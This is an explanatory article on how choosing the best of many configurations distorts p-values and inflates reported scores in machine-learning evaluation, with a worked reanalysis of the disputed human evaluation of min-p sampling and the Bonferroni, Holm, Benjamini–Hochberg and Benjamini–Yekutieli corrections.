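# Significance testing when the reported result is chosen from many configurations

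## How choosing the best result changes what a p-value means

A significance test is a procedure for judging whether a measured effect could plausibly be due to chance. Scientists use these tests to decide which findings to report. Machine-learning researchers now use them too, partly under pressure from reviewers. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, notes that some leading journals and conferences tell reviewers to check whether authors ran a test. The tests are attractive because they limit false positives. When there is no effect, a researcher who uses the customary threshold of 0.05 will report one at most 5% of the time.

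The 5% limit on false alarms holds for a single test that the researcher chose before seeing the data. In machine learning, a researcher, or a program acting for them, usually tries many versions of a system and reports the one that scored best. False alarms then occur much more than 5% of the time, and the reported score is on average higher than the system's true performance.

### The p-value and its threshold

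Suppose an AI agent solves half of all tasks of a certain kind. A researcher rewrites its prompt, the written instructions it works from, and tests the agent on 500 new tasks of that kind. It solves 270 of them, or 54%, and the researcher wants to know whether the new prompt helped.

The null hypothesis is that there is no real effect, which here means that the new version would also solve 50% of tasks in the long run. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Five hundred tosses of a fair coin give 270 or more heads about 4% of the time, so the p-value for solving 270 of 500 tasks is about 0.04 (counting only improvements as extreme). Researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at or below the significance threshold, α (alpha). With α at 0.05, this result is significant.

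A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect, and Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, complains that people rarely state its meaning accurately. It is neither the probability that the null hypothesis is true nor the probability that the finding will fail to replicate, although many researchers believe the latter. When Oakes asked 70 academic psychologists about this in 1986, 60% thought that p = 0.01 implied a 99% chance of another significant result if the study were repeated. Berrar calculates that chance as about 75% in a comparable case, where one classifier beats another over 44 datasets with p = 0.01.

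When the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Everything below about selection depends on this property. A p-value ranks a result among those that chance would produce. A p-value of 0.03 means that the result is in the top 3% of chance results, so chance produces a p-value of 0.03 or less 3% of the time. A useless configuration is therefore as likely to have a p-value near 0 as near 1. (A configuration is one complete set of choices that yields a result, such as a model with its prompt and settings.)

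Let T be the test statistic, the number that the test computes from the data, and let F(t) be the probability under the null hypothesis that T is at most t. If T is continuous, then p = 1 − F(T). For any u between 0 and 1, p ≤ u exactly when T is in the top fraction u of its null distribution. Under the null hypothesis this has probability u, so P(p ≤ u) = u. Setting u = 0.05 gives the 5% guarantee.

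Colquhoun simulated 100,000 t-tests, the standard test for a difference between two means, on pairs of groups with identical true means. Five per cent of the p-values were at or below 0.05, and the same share fell in every other interval of that width, such as 0.55 to 0.60.

P-values from real tests follow the flat distribution only approximately, some more closely than others. In simulations from *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* (Bland, 2013), 4.8% of t-tests on well-behaved data gave p-values below 0.05, but only 3.7% did when the data were heavily skewed. Binary outcomes gave an uneven distribution even with 1,000 observations in each group, and 5.6% of the p-values fell below 0.05. Most machine-learning benchmarks record a pass or a fail on each item, so their p-values are similarly uneven. These deviations are small compared with the effect of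 selection, and the calculations below ignore them.

### The smallest of many p-values

Now let the researcher try m configurations, none of them any better than the baseline, and report the one with the smallest p-value. Statisticians call this selection: choosing what to report after seeing how the candidates scored. Each p-value stays above α with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m of them stay above α with probability (1 − α)^m. The chance that at least one falls to α or below, and therefore that the smallest does, is

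1 − (1 − α)^m.

The middle column shows the formula's values for α = 0.05. The last column shows the median of the smallest p-value, 1 − 0.5^(1/m).

| Configurations tried (m), none truly better | Chance that the smallest p-value is at or below 0.05 | Median smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.13 |
| 12 | 46% | 0.056 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.034 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.007 |

So a researcher who tries 20 worthless configurations will typically have a p-value of about 0.03 to show for it.

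Suppose the researcher in the agent example had written 16 new prompts, none of which made any difference, and had run each on its own 500 tasks. The best of them solved 270. A single prompt would solve at least 270 by luck 4% of the time, but the best of 16 would do so with probability 1 − 0.96^16, or about 48%. The correct p-value for this search is therefore 0.48. A p-value of 0.04 would be correct only if the researcher had singled out the winning prompt in advance, even though its data would be the same.

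By definition, a p-value can depend on the investigator's intentions as well as the data. Berrar writes it as P(T ≥ t(x) | H0, I), where x is the observed data, H0 is the null hypothesis and I stands for the investigator's stopping and testing intentions, including those never carried out. For example, a researcher who is prepared to try 20 configurations and will stop at the first significant one may stop after one or three tests and truthfully report having run no others. If nothing works, this rule still produces a false alarm 64% of the time, because it ends in a "discovery" whenever any of the 20 would have been significant. Counting only the tests in the log can therefore understate the false alarm rate.

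The figures in the table assume that configurations are independent, which they rarely are. Two prompts that differ by a word will succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. If all m configurations behave identically, there is only one test, and the chance of a false alarm is 5% however large m is. If a researcher compares 20 configurations, each as good as the baseline, with a single baseline run, all 20 comparisons are affected by the same chance variation in the baseline's score. When every run uses the same number of tasks, this alone gives the test statistics a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false alarm in one-sided tests falls from 64% to about 34%.

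Bland simulated 10,000 t-tests that all shared some of their data, then repeated the simulation three times. The four histograms of p-values differed from each other, and none was close to flat. P-values that share data rise and fall together, so one search can produce many low ones and the next almost none. Dependence can also be negative, when one configuration tends to do well where another does badly, but it cannot raise the chance of a false alarm above m × α for m tests. For five tests at α = 0.05, that limit is 25%, compared with 23% under independence.

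Trying many configurations doesn't distort a p-value if the choice of which one to report doesn't depend on the scores being tested. Suppose a researcher runs 100 configurations but wrote down beforehand that the report would be about number 37. If number 37 is worthless, its p-value has a 5% probability of being 0.05 or below, whatever the other 99 results are. The same holds if the researcher chooses by rolling a die, by price or on a colleague's hunch, provided the choice carries no information about the scores. The chance of a false alarm is then the average of the configurations' individual 5% chances, which is still 5%. Scores on separate data can also guide the choice, which is why researchers hold data out. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models. It says that the winner's past score and its expected score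 on fresh data differ systematically only once benchmark items have influenced which configuration gets reported. The researcher must also be committed to reporting number 37 even if it does badly, because reporting it only if it does well is another form of selection.

### Three error rates

This example distinguishes three quantities with similar names. A researcher tests 100 configurations against a baseline at α = 0.05. Five are truly better and 95 are not. The tests have 80% power, meaning that they detect each of the five real improvements 80% of the time.

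The researcher can expect to detect four of the five better configurations. On average, 5% of the 95 others, or 4.75, will also be significant by chance. That gives 8.75 expected significant results, of which about 54% are false positives.

The false-positive rate is the probability that a test declares an effect when there is none. Here it is 5% for each of the 95 true null hypotheses. The family-wise error rate, which John Tukey introduced in 1953, is the probability of at least one false positive in the family, the set of tests that the researcher counts together. If the 95 tests are independent, it is 1 − 0.95^95, or about 99%. The false discovery rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg formalised in 1995, is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. In this example it is about 52%, slightly less than the expected number of false positives divided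 by the expected number of significant results.

Unlike the other two, the false discovery rate depends on what fraction of the candidates are real improvements. Colquhoun works through 1,000 tests with 80% power in which 10% of the effects are real. They produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the discoveries are false. That share would be 6% if half of the effects were real and 100% if none were. At one point he calls it the "false positive rate", a common source of confusion. His paper deliberately leaves multiple comparisons aside, so the 1,000 tests could be separate, well-run studies by people who each tested one thing. An automated search over configurations raises the false discovery rate mainly because most of the configurations it tries are not improvements.

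Which error rate a researcher should limit depends on how the results will be used. If the paper will rest on one claim, a single false positive would invalidate it, so the researcher should limit the family-wise error rate, for instance with the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. If the significant configurations will be tested again, a few false positives among them do little harm. The researcher can then limit the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which discards fewer real improvements than the Bonferroni correction.

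In this example, with independent scores and one-sided tests, the configuration with the smallest p-value among the 100 is one of the five truly better ones about 93% of the time. However, its measured advantage over the baseline is on average about 1.5 times the true advantage.

### Why the best score is too high

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best observed score to exceed the true performance of the configuration that achieved it. The name comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of an oil lease is the most likely to win it.

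Each of the 16 useless prompts is run on its own 500 tasks. Its measured success rate is the true rate, 50%, plus an error. The typical size of that error is the standard error, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points. The 16 errors are independent and nearly normal, and choosing the best prompt selects the largest. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best prompt appears to beat 50% by about 1.77 × 2.24 = 4.0 points. Its measured rate is therefore about 54%, the same 270 tasks out of 500 that looked significant at the outset, although its true rate is 50%.

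When N candidates are equally good, the best score overstates the winner's true performance by σ × m_N on average, where σ is the standard error and m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the winner's curse of auctions and the "optimizer's curse" of decision analysis from this formula. The multiplier m_N rises steeply at first and then slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On 500 tasks near 50% accuracy, the expected overstatement is 1.3 points for the better of two candidates and 5.6 points for the best of a hundred. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. Arbuzov also shows that among ten equally good candidates, one whose score had no error would come first only if the other nine all had errors that lowered their scores, which happens in about one of 500 such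 comparisons.

When candidates truly differ, some of the winner's lead is real, so the overstatement shrinks. Arbuzov multiplies it by √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of score variation that reflects true quality. If half the variation among the 16 prompts were real, the best one would look 2.8 points better than it is, rather than 4.

The bias is upward whether or not the errors are normal. In any experiment, the highest observed score is at least as high as the observed score of the truly best configuration. Averaging over experiments preserves this inequality, so the expected maximum of the estimates is at least the maximum of their expectations. *Valuing Winners*, a 2026 paper on randomised experiments, starts from this inequality and notes that some researchers measure the winner's curse by comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, while others compare it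 with the true value of the option that won. The paper bases the choice of measure on what the experimenter needs to decide. If configuration A truly scores 52% and B 50%, and B wins with an observed 55%, the overstatement is 3 points on the first measure and 5 on the second. The second measure is the relevant one for anyone about to deploy B.

A significance threshold is itself a selection rule, and it inflates the estimates that pass it even when the researcher has run no search. Colquhoun simulated experiments comparing two groups of 16 with a true difference of 1.0. About 78% of the tests were significant, and the average difference among those was 1.14, because experiments that overestimated the difference by chance were more likely to reach significance.

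The 4 points above are for configurations with separate tasks, but most machine-learning comparisons run every candidate on the same test items. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect of choosing the best result from such a comparison in a small AutoML system, a program that automatically searches for a good model for a given dataset. For each dataset, they compared the best test score among all candidates with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation sample would have picked. The average gap grew with the length of the search, from 0.11 accuracy points after two candidates to 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80. But a standard approximation that treats the candidates' errors as independent, σ√(2 ln K) for K candidates, had predicted 1.30 points.

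Most of the discrepancy arises because the candidates share a test sample. If the sample happens to contain easy rows, every candidate's score rises together, so selection can exploit only the errors that differ between candidates. For the 16 prompts, if all of them ran on the same 500 tasks and their scores correlated at 0.75, the overstatement would halve to 2 points. Another part of the discrepancy comes from the approximation, which is too large even for independent errors (2.72 for 40 candidates, against an exact expected maximum of 2.16). Zhang and Zhao add that they measured the gap relative to a candidate that was already well chosen. The gap also varied widely around its average. It was exactly zero on two thirds of the datasets, because both rules chose the same candidate, and reached 3.25 points on one.

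Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open-weight language models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The best prompt found by random search scored 3.1 points above their reference value in mathematics and 1.9 points above it in law. The best prompt found by the prompt optimiser DSPy scored 1.4 and 1.0 points above it, respectively.

These figures probably overstate the winner's curse. The reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about a tenth more weight. The weights are therefore nearly equal, so any real advantage of the best prompt is counted as error. One of the baselines in the same experiment gives a fairer estimate. It picks the best prompt on part of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over repeated random splits. Its estimate was 0.7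 to 0.9 points below the best observed score in all four settings. This bias is modest, but many published improvements are no larger.

### Jensen and Cohen on learning algorithms

Machine-learning researchers had a general account of the problem by 2000, when David Jensen and Paul Cohen published *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*. An induction algorithm, a program that learns a model from examples, repeatedly generates candidate pieces of a model, scores each one on the training data and keeps the one with the highest score. Jensen and Cohen called this a multiple comparison procedure and argued that it caused three faults that researchers had been treating separately.

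They illustrated this with the hiring of an investment adviser. Each candidate must predict, on each of 14 days, whether the stock market will close up or down. A candidate who is guessing gets 11 or more days right with a probability of 0.029, so 11 is a suitable pass mark for a single candidate. But if ten candidates apply and all of them are guessing, the probability that at least one reaches 11 is 1 − (1 − 0.029)^10, or about 25%, which makes 11 much too low a pass mark for the best of ten.

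Learning algorithms make the employer's mistake at several points. A program that builds a decision tree, a model that classifies cases by a sequence of questions, has to choose which attribute to test next. An attribute with 21 distinct values offers 20 places to split the data, while a yes-or-no attribute offers one. The program scores each attribute by its best split, so the attribute with many values has 20 chances to score well by luck and is chosen too often, which is called an attribute selection error. Overfitting, in which a model grows parts that fit accidents of the training data, occurs when the program adds the best of many possible branches because its score passes a threshold meant for a single branch. In oversearching, a more thorough search can return a model that predicts worse on new data, because every extra candidate raises the best score expected from chance alone.

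Jensen and Cohen discussed remedies including the Bonferroni adjustment, cross-validation (which scores each candidate on data that did not shape it) and randomisation testing. In a randomisation test, the researcher shuffles the outcomes among the training examples, which destroys any real relationship, and reruns the whole search. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of best scores from searches with nothing to find, and the researcher compares the actual best score with that distribution. Each rerun covers the same overlapping candidates as the original search, so the method accounts for their correlation without anyone having to estimate it.

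## Twelve tests in one study: the human evaluation of min-p sampling

Selecting a result from only a dozen tests can mislead, and many ordinary papers contain that many. In 2025, critics disputed one such paper, a study in which people rated stories written by a language model. They published the p-value of every comparison they made, so the study is a good example for applying the standard corrections.

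### The sampler and the study

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature setting evens out the probabilities, which makes the text more varied and eventually turns it into nonsense. Most samplers therefore discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest probability.

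Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 has a cut-off of 8% and keeps only the first. If the top token had a probability of 10%, the same min-p setting would keep every token with a probability of at least 1%. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and argued that it allows higher temperatures without a loss of coherence. The paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which selected it for an oral presentation.

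Part of their evidence was a survey of 70 people, of whom 54 passed the attention checks. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote short stories using min-p, top-p and standard sampling, which discards no tokens. The study used three temperatures (1, 2 and 3) and two "diversity" settings, making six conditions. Top-p used p = 0.1 at the low diversity setting and 0.9 at the high one, while min-p used 0.2 and 0.05. Participants read three stories from each sampler in each condition and rated each set of three from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity, meaning how different the stories felt from one another.

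The version of the min-p paper that reviewers saw left out the ratings of standard sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, quote it as claiming that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", with a paired t-test giving p < 0.05. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the original authors publicly explained that they got this p-value by pooling the ratings over both metrics, all temperatures and both diversity settings, and running a single test.

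### Twelve p-values

Schaeffer and his co-authors used the published ratings to test the high-diversity settings one at a time. They compared min-p with each of the other two samplers, on each of the two metrics, at each of the three temperatures, which makes 12 tests.

Each of the twelve tests was a one-sided paired t-test. The t-value is the average difference between a participant's ratings of min-p and the rival sampler, divided by the standard error of that average. At temperature 1, for example, min-p averaged 8.02 for quality and top-p 7.67. The difference of 0.35 is 2.05 standard errors, so t = 2.05. The test had 52 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of participants, which implies 53 participants, although Nguyen and colleagues report 54 valid responses. If min-p had no advantage, a t-value at least this high would occur about 2.3% of the time, so p = 0.023.

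The table lists the 12 p-values from smallest to largest. The last three columns give the threshold that each correction applies at that rank when the overall error rate is 0.05.

| Rank | Comparison | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | standard, quality, temperature 3 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | top-p, diversity, temperature 1 | 0.006 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |
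| 3 | top-p, quality, temperature 1 | 0.023 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | top-p, quality, temperature 3 | 0.025 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 | 0.0054 |
| 5 | standard, diversity, temperature 2 | 0.034 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 | 0.0067 |
| 6 | top-p, diversity, temperature 2 | 0.078 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0081 |
| 7 | top-p, quality, temperature 2 | 0.121 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 | 0.0094 |
| 8 | top-p, diversity, temperature 3 | 0.195 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | 0.0107 |
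| 9 | standard, diversity, temperature 3 | 0.201 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 | 0.0121 |
| 10 | standard, quality, temperature 2 | 0.260 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 | 0.0134 |
| 11 | standard, quality, temperature 1 | 0.370 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 | 0.0148 |
| 12 | standard, diversity, temperature 1 | 0.378 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0161 |

Without correction, five of the 12 results are significant at 0.05. If min-p had no advantage anywhere, the expected number of significant results would be at most 0.6. Five is a lot more than that, but the tests share participants and scores, so false positives would tend to occur together.

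### Bonferroni and Holm

With 12 tests, the Bonferroni threshold for a family-wise error rate of 0.05 is 0.05/12 = 0.0042, and only the smallest p-value passes. For a rate of 0.01, the threshold would be 0.00083, and none would pass.

This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. If k of the 12 null hypotheses are true, each of those k tests has at most a 0.05/12 chance of a false positive. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So the chance of at least one false positive is at most k × 0.05/12, which is at most 5% because k is at most 12.

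This argument assumes nothing about how the tests are related, so the guarantee holds however they depend on one another. But when tests overlap heavily, the sum counts the same errors many times and the correction is stricter than it needs to be. A randomisation test like the one Jensen and Cohen discussed would account for the overlap. In this study, a researcher could pick participants at random, reverse the sign of every difference for those participants, record the largest of the 12 t-values and repeat this thousands of times.

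Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee, also under any dependence between the tests, and never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, then 0.05/10 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.001 passes but 0.006 is above 0.05/11 ≈ 0.0045, so the procedure ends with one significant result.

The looser thresholds are safe because all k true null hypotheses remain unrejected until the first false positive, so the divisor is still at least k when it occurs. A first false positive therefore requires at least one of their k p-values to be at or below 0.05/k. By the same sum of probabilities, that happens at most 5% of the time.

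Both procedures reduce power. If the true difference is 0.35 points and the standard error is 0.17, which are close to the survey's estimates for quality at temperature 1, a single uncorrected test would detect the difference roughly 65% of the time. A test at the Bonferroni threshold would detect it about 25% of the time.

### Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. Its threshold at rank i is i × 0.05/12. The researcher finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and declares the results at that rank and all lower ranks significant. In the table, the p-value at rank 2 is 0.006, which is below its threshold of 0.0083, and no later p-value is below its threshold, so two results are significant.

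The thresholds follow from an estimate of the number of false positives. If the researcher declares every p-value at or below 0.0083 significant, 12 tests will produce at most 12 × 0.0083 = 0.1 false positives on average. Two results passed, and 0.1 is 5% of two. Had three passed at 0.0125, the average would be at most 0.15, again 5%.

Because the procedure uses the highest passing rank, a p-value that misses its own threshold is still significant if a larger one meets its threshold. With a tolerated rate of 10% instead of 5%, every threshold doubles and five results are significant, with p-values up to 0.034. A researcher has to fix the rate before seeing the results.

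Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a low p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes low p-values elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests meet this condition if their statistics are jointly normal and no two are negatively correlated. The min-p tests probably come close, because each min-p rating enters two comparisons and the same people rated everything. But some participants may have rated a set of stories lower for quality because they found it more diverse, which would push correlations in the negative direction. Schaeffer and his co-authors do not report the correlations.

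Researchers who can't vouch for positive dependence can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the false discovery rate under any dependence. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12, which is about 3.10. The proof cuts the range of a true null's p-value into slices, each as wide as the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold at rank 1, so the p-value is equally likely to fall in any of them. A p-value in slice k can be a false positive only if the procedure declares at least k results significant, so it makes up at most 1/k of them. Adding up the slices shows that dependence can inflate the false discovery rate by a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, and dividing the thresholds by that sum cancels the inflation.

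For the min-p data, the outcome depends on the rounding of one p-value. The threshold at rank 1 is 0.05/(12 × 3.10) = 0.00134. The published p-value of 0.001 is below it, which would make one result significant. But the published t-value is 3.13, and with 52 degrees of freedom the probability of a t-value at least that high is 0.00143, just above the threshold, so no result is significant. Significance would have required a t-value slightly over 3.15.

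Bonferroni finds one significant result here and Benjamini–Yekutieli finds none, although Bonferroni is usually stricter. The false discovery rate cannot exceed the family-wise error rate, because the share of false positives among the significant results is at most one, and is zero when there are no false positives. Bonferroni therefore also controls the false discovery rate, under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold exceeds Bonferroni's only from the fourth-smallest p-value on, so the procedure is worth using only when a researcher expects several real effects.

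### Better in every setting

These procedures can identify settings in which min-p was better, but they don't test the claim that started the dispute, that min-p was better in *every* setting. That claim needs a different kind of test, and Schaeffer and his co-authors suggest the intersection-union test.

The null hypothesis is that min-p fails to beat its rival in at least one comparison, and the alternative is that min-p wins them all. The researcher accepts the alternative only if all 12 tests are significant at 0.05, which means the largest p-value is at or below 0.05. The 0.05 threshold doesn't need to be divided by 12. If the null hypothesis is true, min-p has no advantage in at least one comparison, and the test for that comparison will be significant at most 5% of the time. All 12 tests can be significant only when that one is, so this also happens at most 5% of the time, however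 the tests depend on each other.

The largest p-value is 0.378, for diversity against standard sampling at temperature 1, so the claim fails by a wide margin. The critics were a little harsh, because the sentence they quote is only about top-p. But the claim still fails on the six top-p comparisons alone, where the largest p-value is 0.195.

This failure doesn't show that the claim is false. The intersection-union test has very little power when there are many comparisons. If min-p were truly better in all 12, and each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, all 12 would reach significance only 7% of the time (0.8^12) if the tests were independent. Min-p's average rating was higher than its rival's in all 12 high-diversity comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues could have reported that as a description of their sample, but the survey was too small to establish it for a wider population of raters.

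The critics overstate their own result in the same way. They write that their reanalysis demonstrates that min-p did not outperform the other samplers and is indistinguishable from them in almost all settings. A p-value of 0.078 or 0.121 means only that the survey was inconclusive.

### What the pooled test measured

A t-test on ratings pooled over all settings measures whether min-p scored higher than top-p on average. It is a single test, so it needs no correction. But the average difference was high even though most of the individual differences were small.

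Across the 12 combinations of metric, temperature and diversity setting, min-p averaged 1.8 points more than top-p. The gap was 3.2 points in the low-diversity settings and 0.4 in the high-diversity settings. About 90% of the pooled difference therefore came from the low-diversity settings, so the pooled test mostly detected that top-p's value there, p = 0.1, was badly chosen. At that value, top-p keeps only the few tokens that make up the first 10% of probability, usually a single token. The model then writes almost the same story each time, and participants rated its diversity between 1.8 and 2.4 out of 10.

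A fairer version would pool only the high-diversity ratings, by averaging each participant's six differences between min-p and top-p and testing that average. The published figures are enough to bound the result. The standard error of the average cannot exceed the average of the six separate standard errors, so the t-value is at least 1.75 and the one-sided p-value is at most 0.043. In these data, min-p did beat top-p on average, by 0.37 points on a ten-point scale. Against standard sampling, the same calculation guarantees only a t-value of at least 1.2, and the p-value could be as high as 0.12. Nobody chose this test in advance, so it is weaker evidence than its p-value implies. The data could still have supported a modest claim that min-p beats top-p on average, but the original paper claimed much more.

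### The critics' own choices

People who reanalyse a study also make choices after seeing the data. The critics used one-sided tests, which favoured min-p. They also grouped the tests against both rivals into one family of 12, which mattered more for some corrections than for others. The table gives the number of significant results under the alternative choices, with p-values recomputed from the published t-values.

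| Family (high-diversity ratings only) | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, one-sided (as published) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All 12, two-sided | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Six against top-p, one-sided | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Six against standard sampling, one-sided | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bonferroni and Holm always give one significant result. Benjamini–Hochberg gives three when the family contains only the top-p comparisons, which the original claim was about. Researchers disagree about what belongs in a family, and both sides can cite this study.

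The most consequential choice was to drop the low-diversity settings, for which the critics give three reasons. Min-p is promoted as offering quality and diversity together, so the high-diversity setting is the relevant one. The original authors had publicly told them that the low settings "were quite experimental". And they considered p = 0.1 a poor value for top-p, which the original authors changed to 0.9 in a later study. The last reason is the most convincing, because anyone who knows how top-p works could have objected to that value without seeing the ratings.

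The critics did not publish p-values for the other 12 of the 24 comparisons, but Nguyen and colleagues now print the averages and standard errors, which are enough to calculate minimum t-values. The standard error of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard errors, so dividing the difference in averages by that sum gives the minimum. Five of the six low-diversity comparisons between min-p and top-p have t-values of at least 3.5. All five pass the Bonferroni threshold for 24 tests, 0.0021, and so does the one high-diversity result that passed before. At least six of 24 comparisons would therefore be significant, compared with one of 12. The number rises despite the stricter correction because the added tests include several that min-p was very unlikely to lose.

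The claim that min-p wins everywhere does not hold across all 24 comparisons. In the low-diversity settings, min-p's average rating was lower than standard sampling's in four of six comparisons. The largest gap was in diversity at temperature 1, where standard sampling scored 7.08 and min-p 5.83. The original paper left out the standard-sampling ratings, so its readers could not have known this. Min-p's average was higher than top-p's in all 12 comparisons.

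Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a further problem, which is that every participant read the same stories, three for each sampler in each condition. The p-values account for how much the result would vary with different raters, but not with different stories. Standard sampling gives some idea of how large the variation between stories is. It has no cut-off to adjust, so the low- and high-diversity settings tested the same configuration twice. At temperature 1, its quality score was 7.55 in one setting and 7.96 in the other, and its diversity score was 7.08 and 7.66. The stories, or their position in the survey, moved the ratings by as much as min-p's average lead over top-p in the high-diversity settings.

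Participants also said in their own words which sampler they preferred. According to the critics, the original paper reported that people frequently found min-p's output more coherent and creative. The critics classified the responses themselves and found that more people preferred standard sampling than min-p, and only slightly more preferred min-p than top-p.

### The revised paper and the second study

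Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings to their results table during the final revision, but their description of the method still mentions only two samplers. They now write that min-p consistently outperformed top-p, especially at higher temperatures, where top-p's scores "declined sharply". The table shows no sharp decline in the high-diversity settings, where top-p's quality score was 7.67 at temperature 1, 7.75 at temperature 2 and 7.11 at temperature 3, and its diversity score was higher at temperature 3 than at temperature 1.

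Their main defence is that the survey was not sensitive enough. Participants gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage that made little sense, generated by standard sampling at temperature 3. So they ran a second survey with different software, a single complete story per condition instead of three short ones, more reading time and an instruction to mark down incoherent text. They also used more conventional cut-offs, 0.9 and 0.95 for top-p and 0.1 and 0.05 for min-p.

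The order of operations also changed. In the first survey the software discarded tokens and then applied the temperature, while in the second it applied the temperature first. The order affects which tokens are kept. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to finish a sentence about rainbows and the refraction of light. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowers the probability of the token "light" from 98.3% to 34.4% and raises that of "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. A sampler that discards first does so before the temperature inflates the probability of "water". If the temperature comes first, top-p keeps "water" along with a long tail of worse candidates, while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 drops it because the cut-off is 3.44%.

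At temperature 3 in the second survey, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality, top-p at 0.9 scored 1.23 and standard sampling scored 1.03. Differences this large would remain significant after correcting for any realistic number of tests. At temperature 1, the same three samplers scored 7.57, 6.67 and 7.43, with standard errors of about 0.3.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that min-p holds up at high temperatures where other methods fail, even if it scores lower there than at low temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody who wants good stories would choose those temperatures. The best quality scores were 7.57 for min-p, 7.43 for standard sampling and 7.37 for top-p, a negligible difference. The diversity result depends on one disputed score. The revised paper gives min-p 7.80 at temperature 2 with the 0.05 cut-off, well above top-p's best of 6.97, but Schaeffer and colleagues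 say the ratings posted online average 5.80 for that condition. If they are right, min-p's best diversity score is 7.10, and its lead over top-p is about a third of a standard error.

The dispute is unresolved. In April 2026, Schaeffer (2026) wrote in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that the original authors had corrected some of the data but had not updated their central claims. He and his co-authors had raised the matter with the conference's programme chairs, who told them to post a comment on the review site. By then, reviewers had rejected the critics' paper more than once, and one conference had referred it for an ethics review. A prize-winning 2025 paper on the sameness of language-model output tried min-p as a way to increase diversity. The output stayed much the same, and the paper concluded that the remedy had to come from training.

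## Which comparisons published corrections count

A correction for multiple tests limits errors only among the tests the researcher includes. In the min-p dispute, the number of results that remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction depended on whether it covered all 12 comparisons or only the six with top-p. Researchers differ widely in which tests they include, and what a reader can conclude from a headline result depends on that choice.

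### Every pair, or only the neighbours

A ranking of nine models seems to make eight claims, one for each step between neighbouring ranks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, counted 36, one for every pair of models. The scores came from a table in the report that introduced Llama 3, and give accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions. They run from 69.4% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas tested each pair and applied Holm's procedure to all 36 p-values. Five of the eight neighbouring gaps were significant. The other three were GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B's over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over GPT-4o (0.8). All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. (An adjusted p-value is the original multiplied up to account for the other tests, so that it can be compared with 0.05 directly.)

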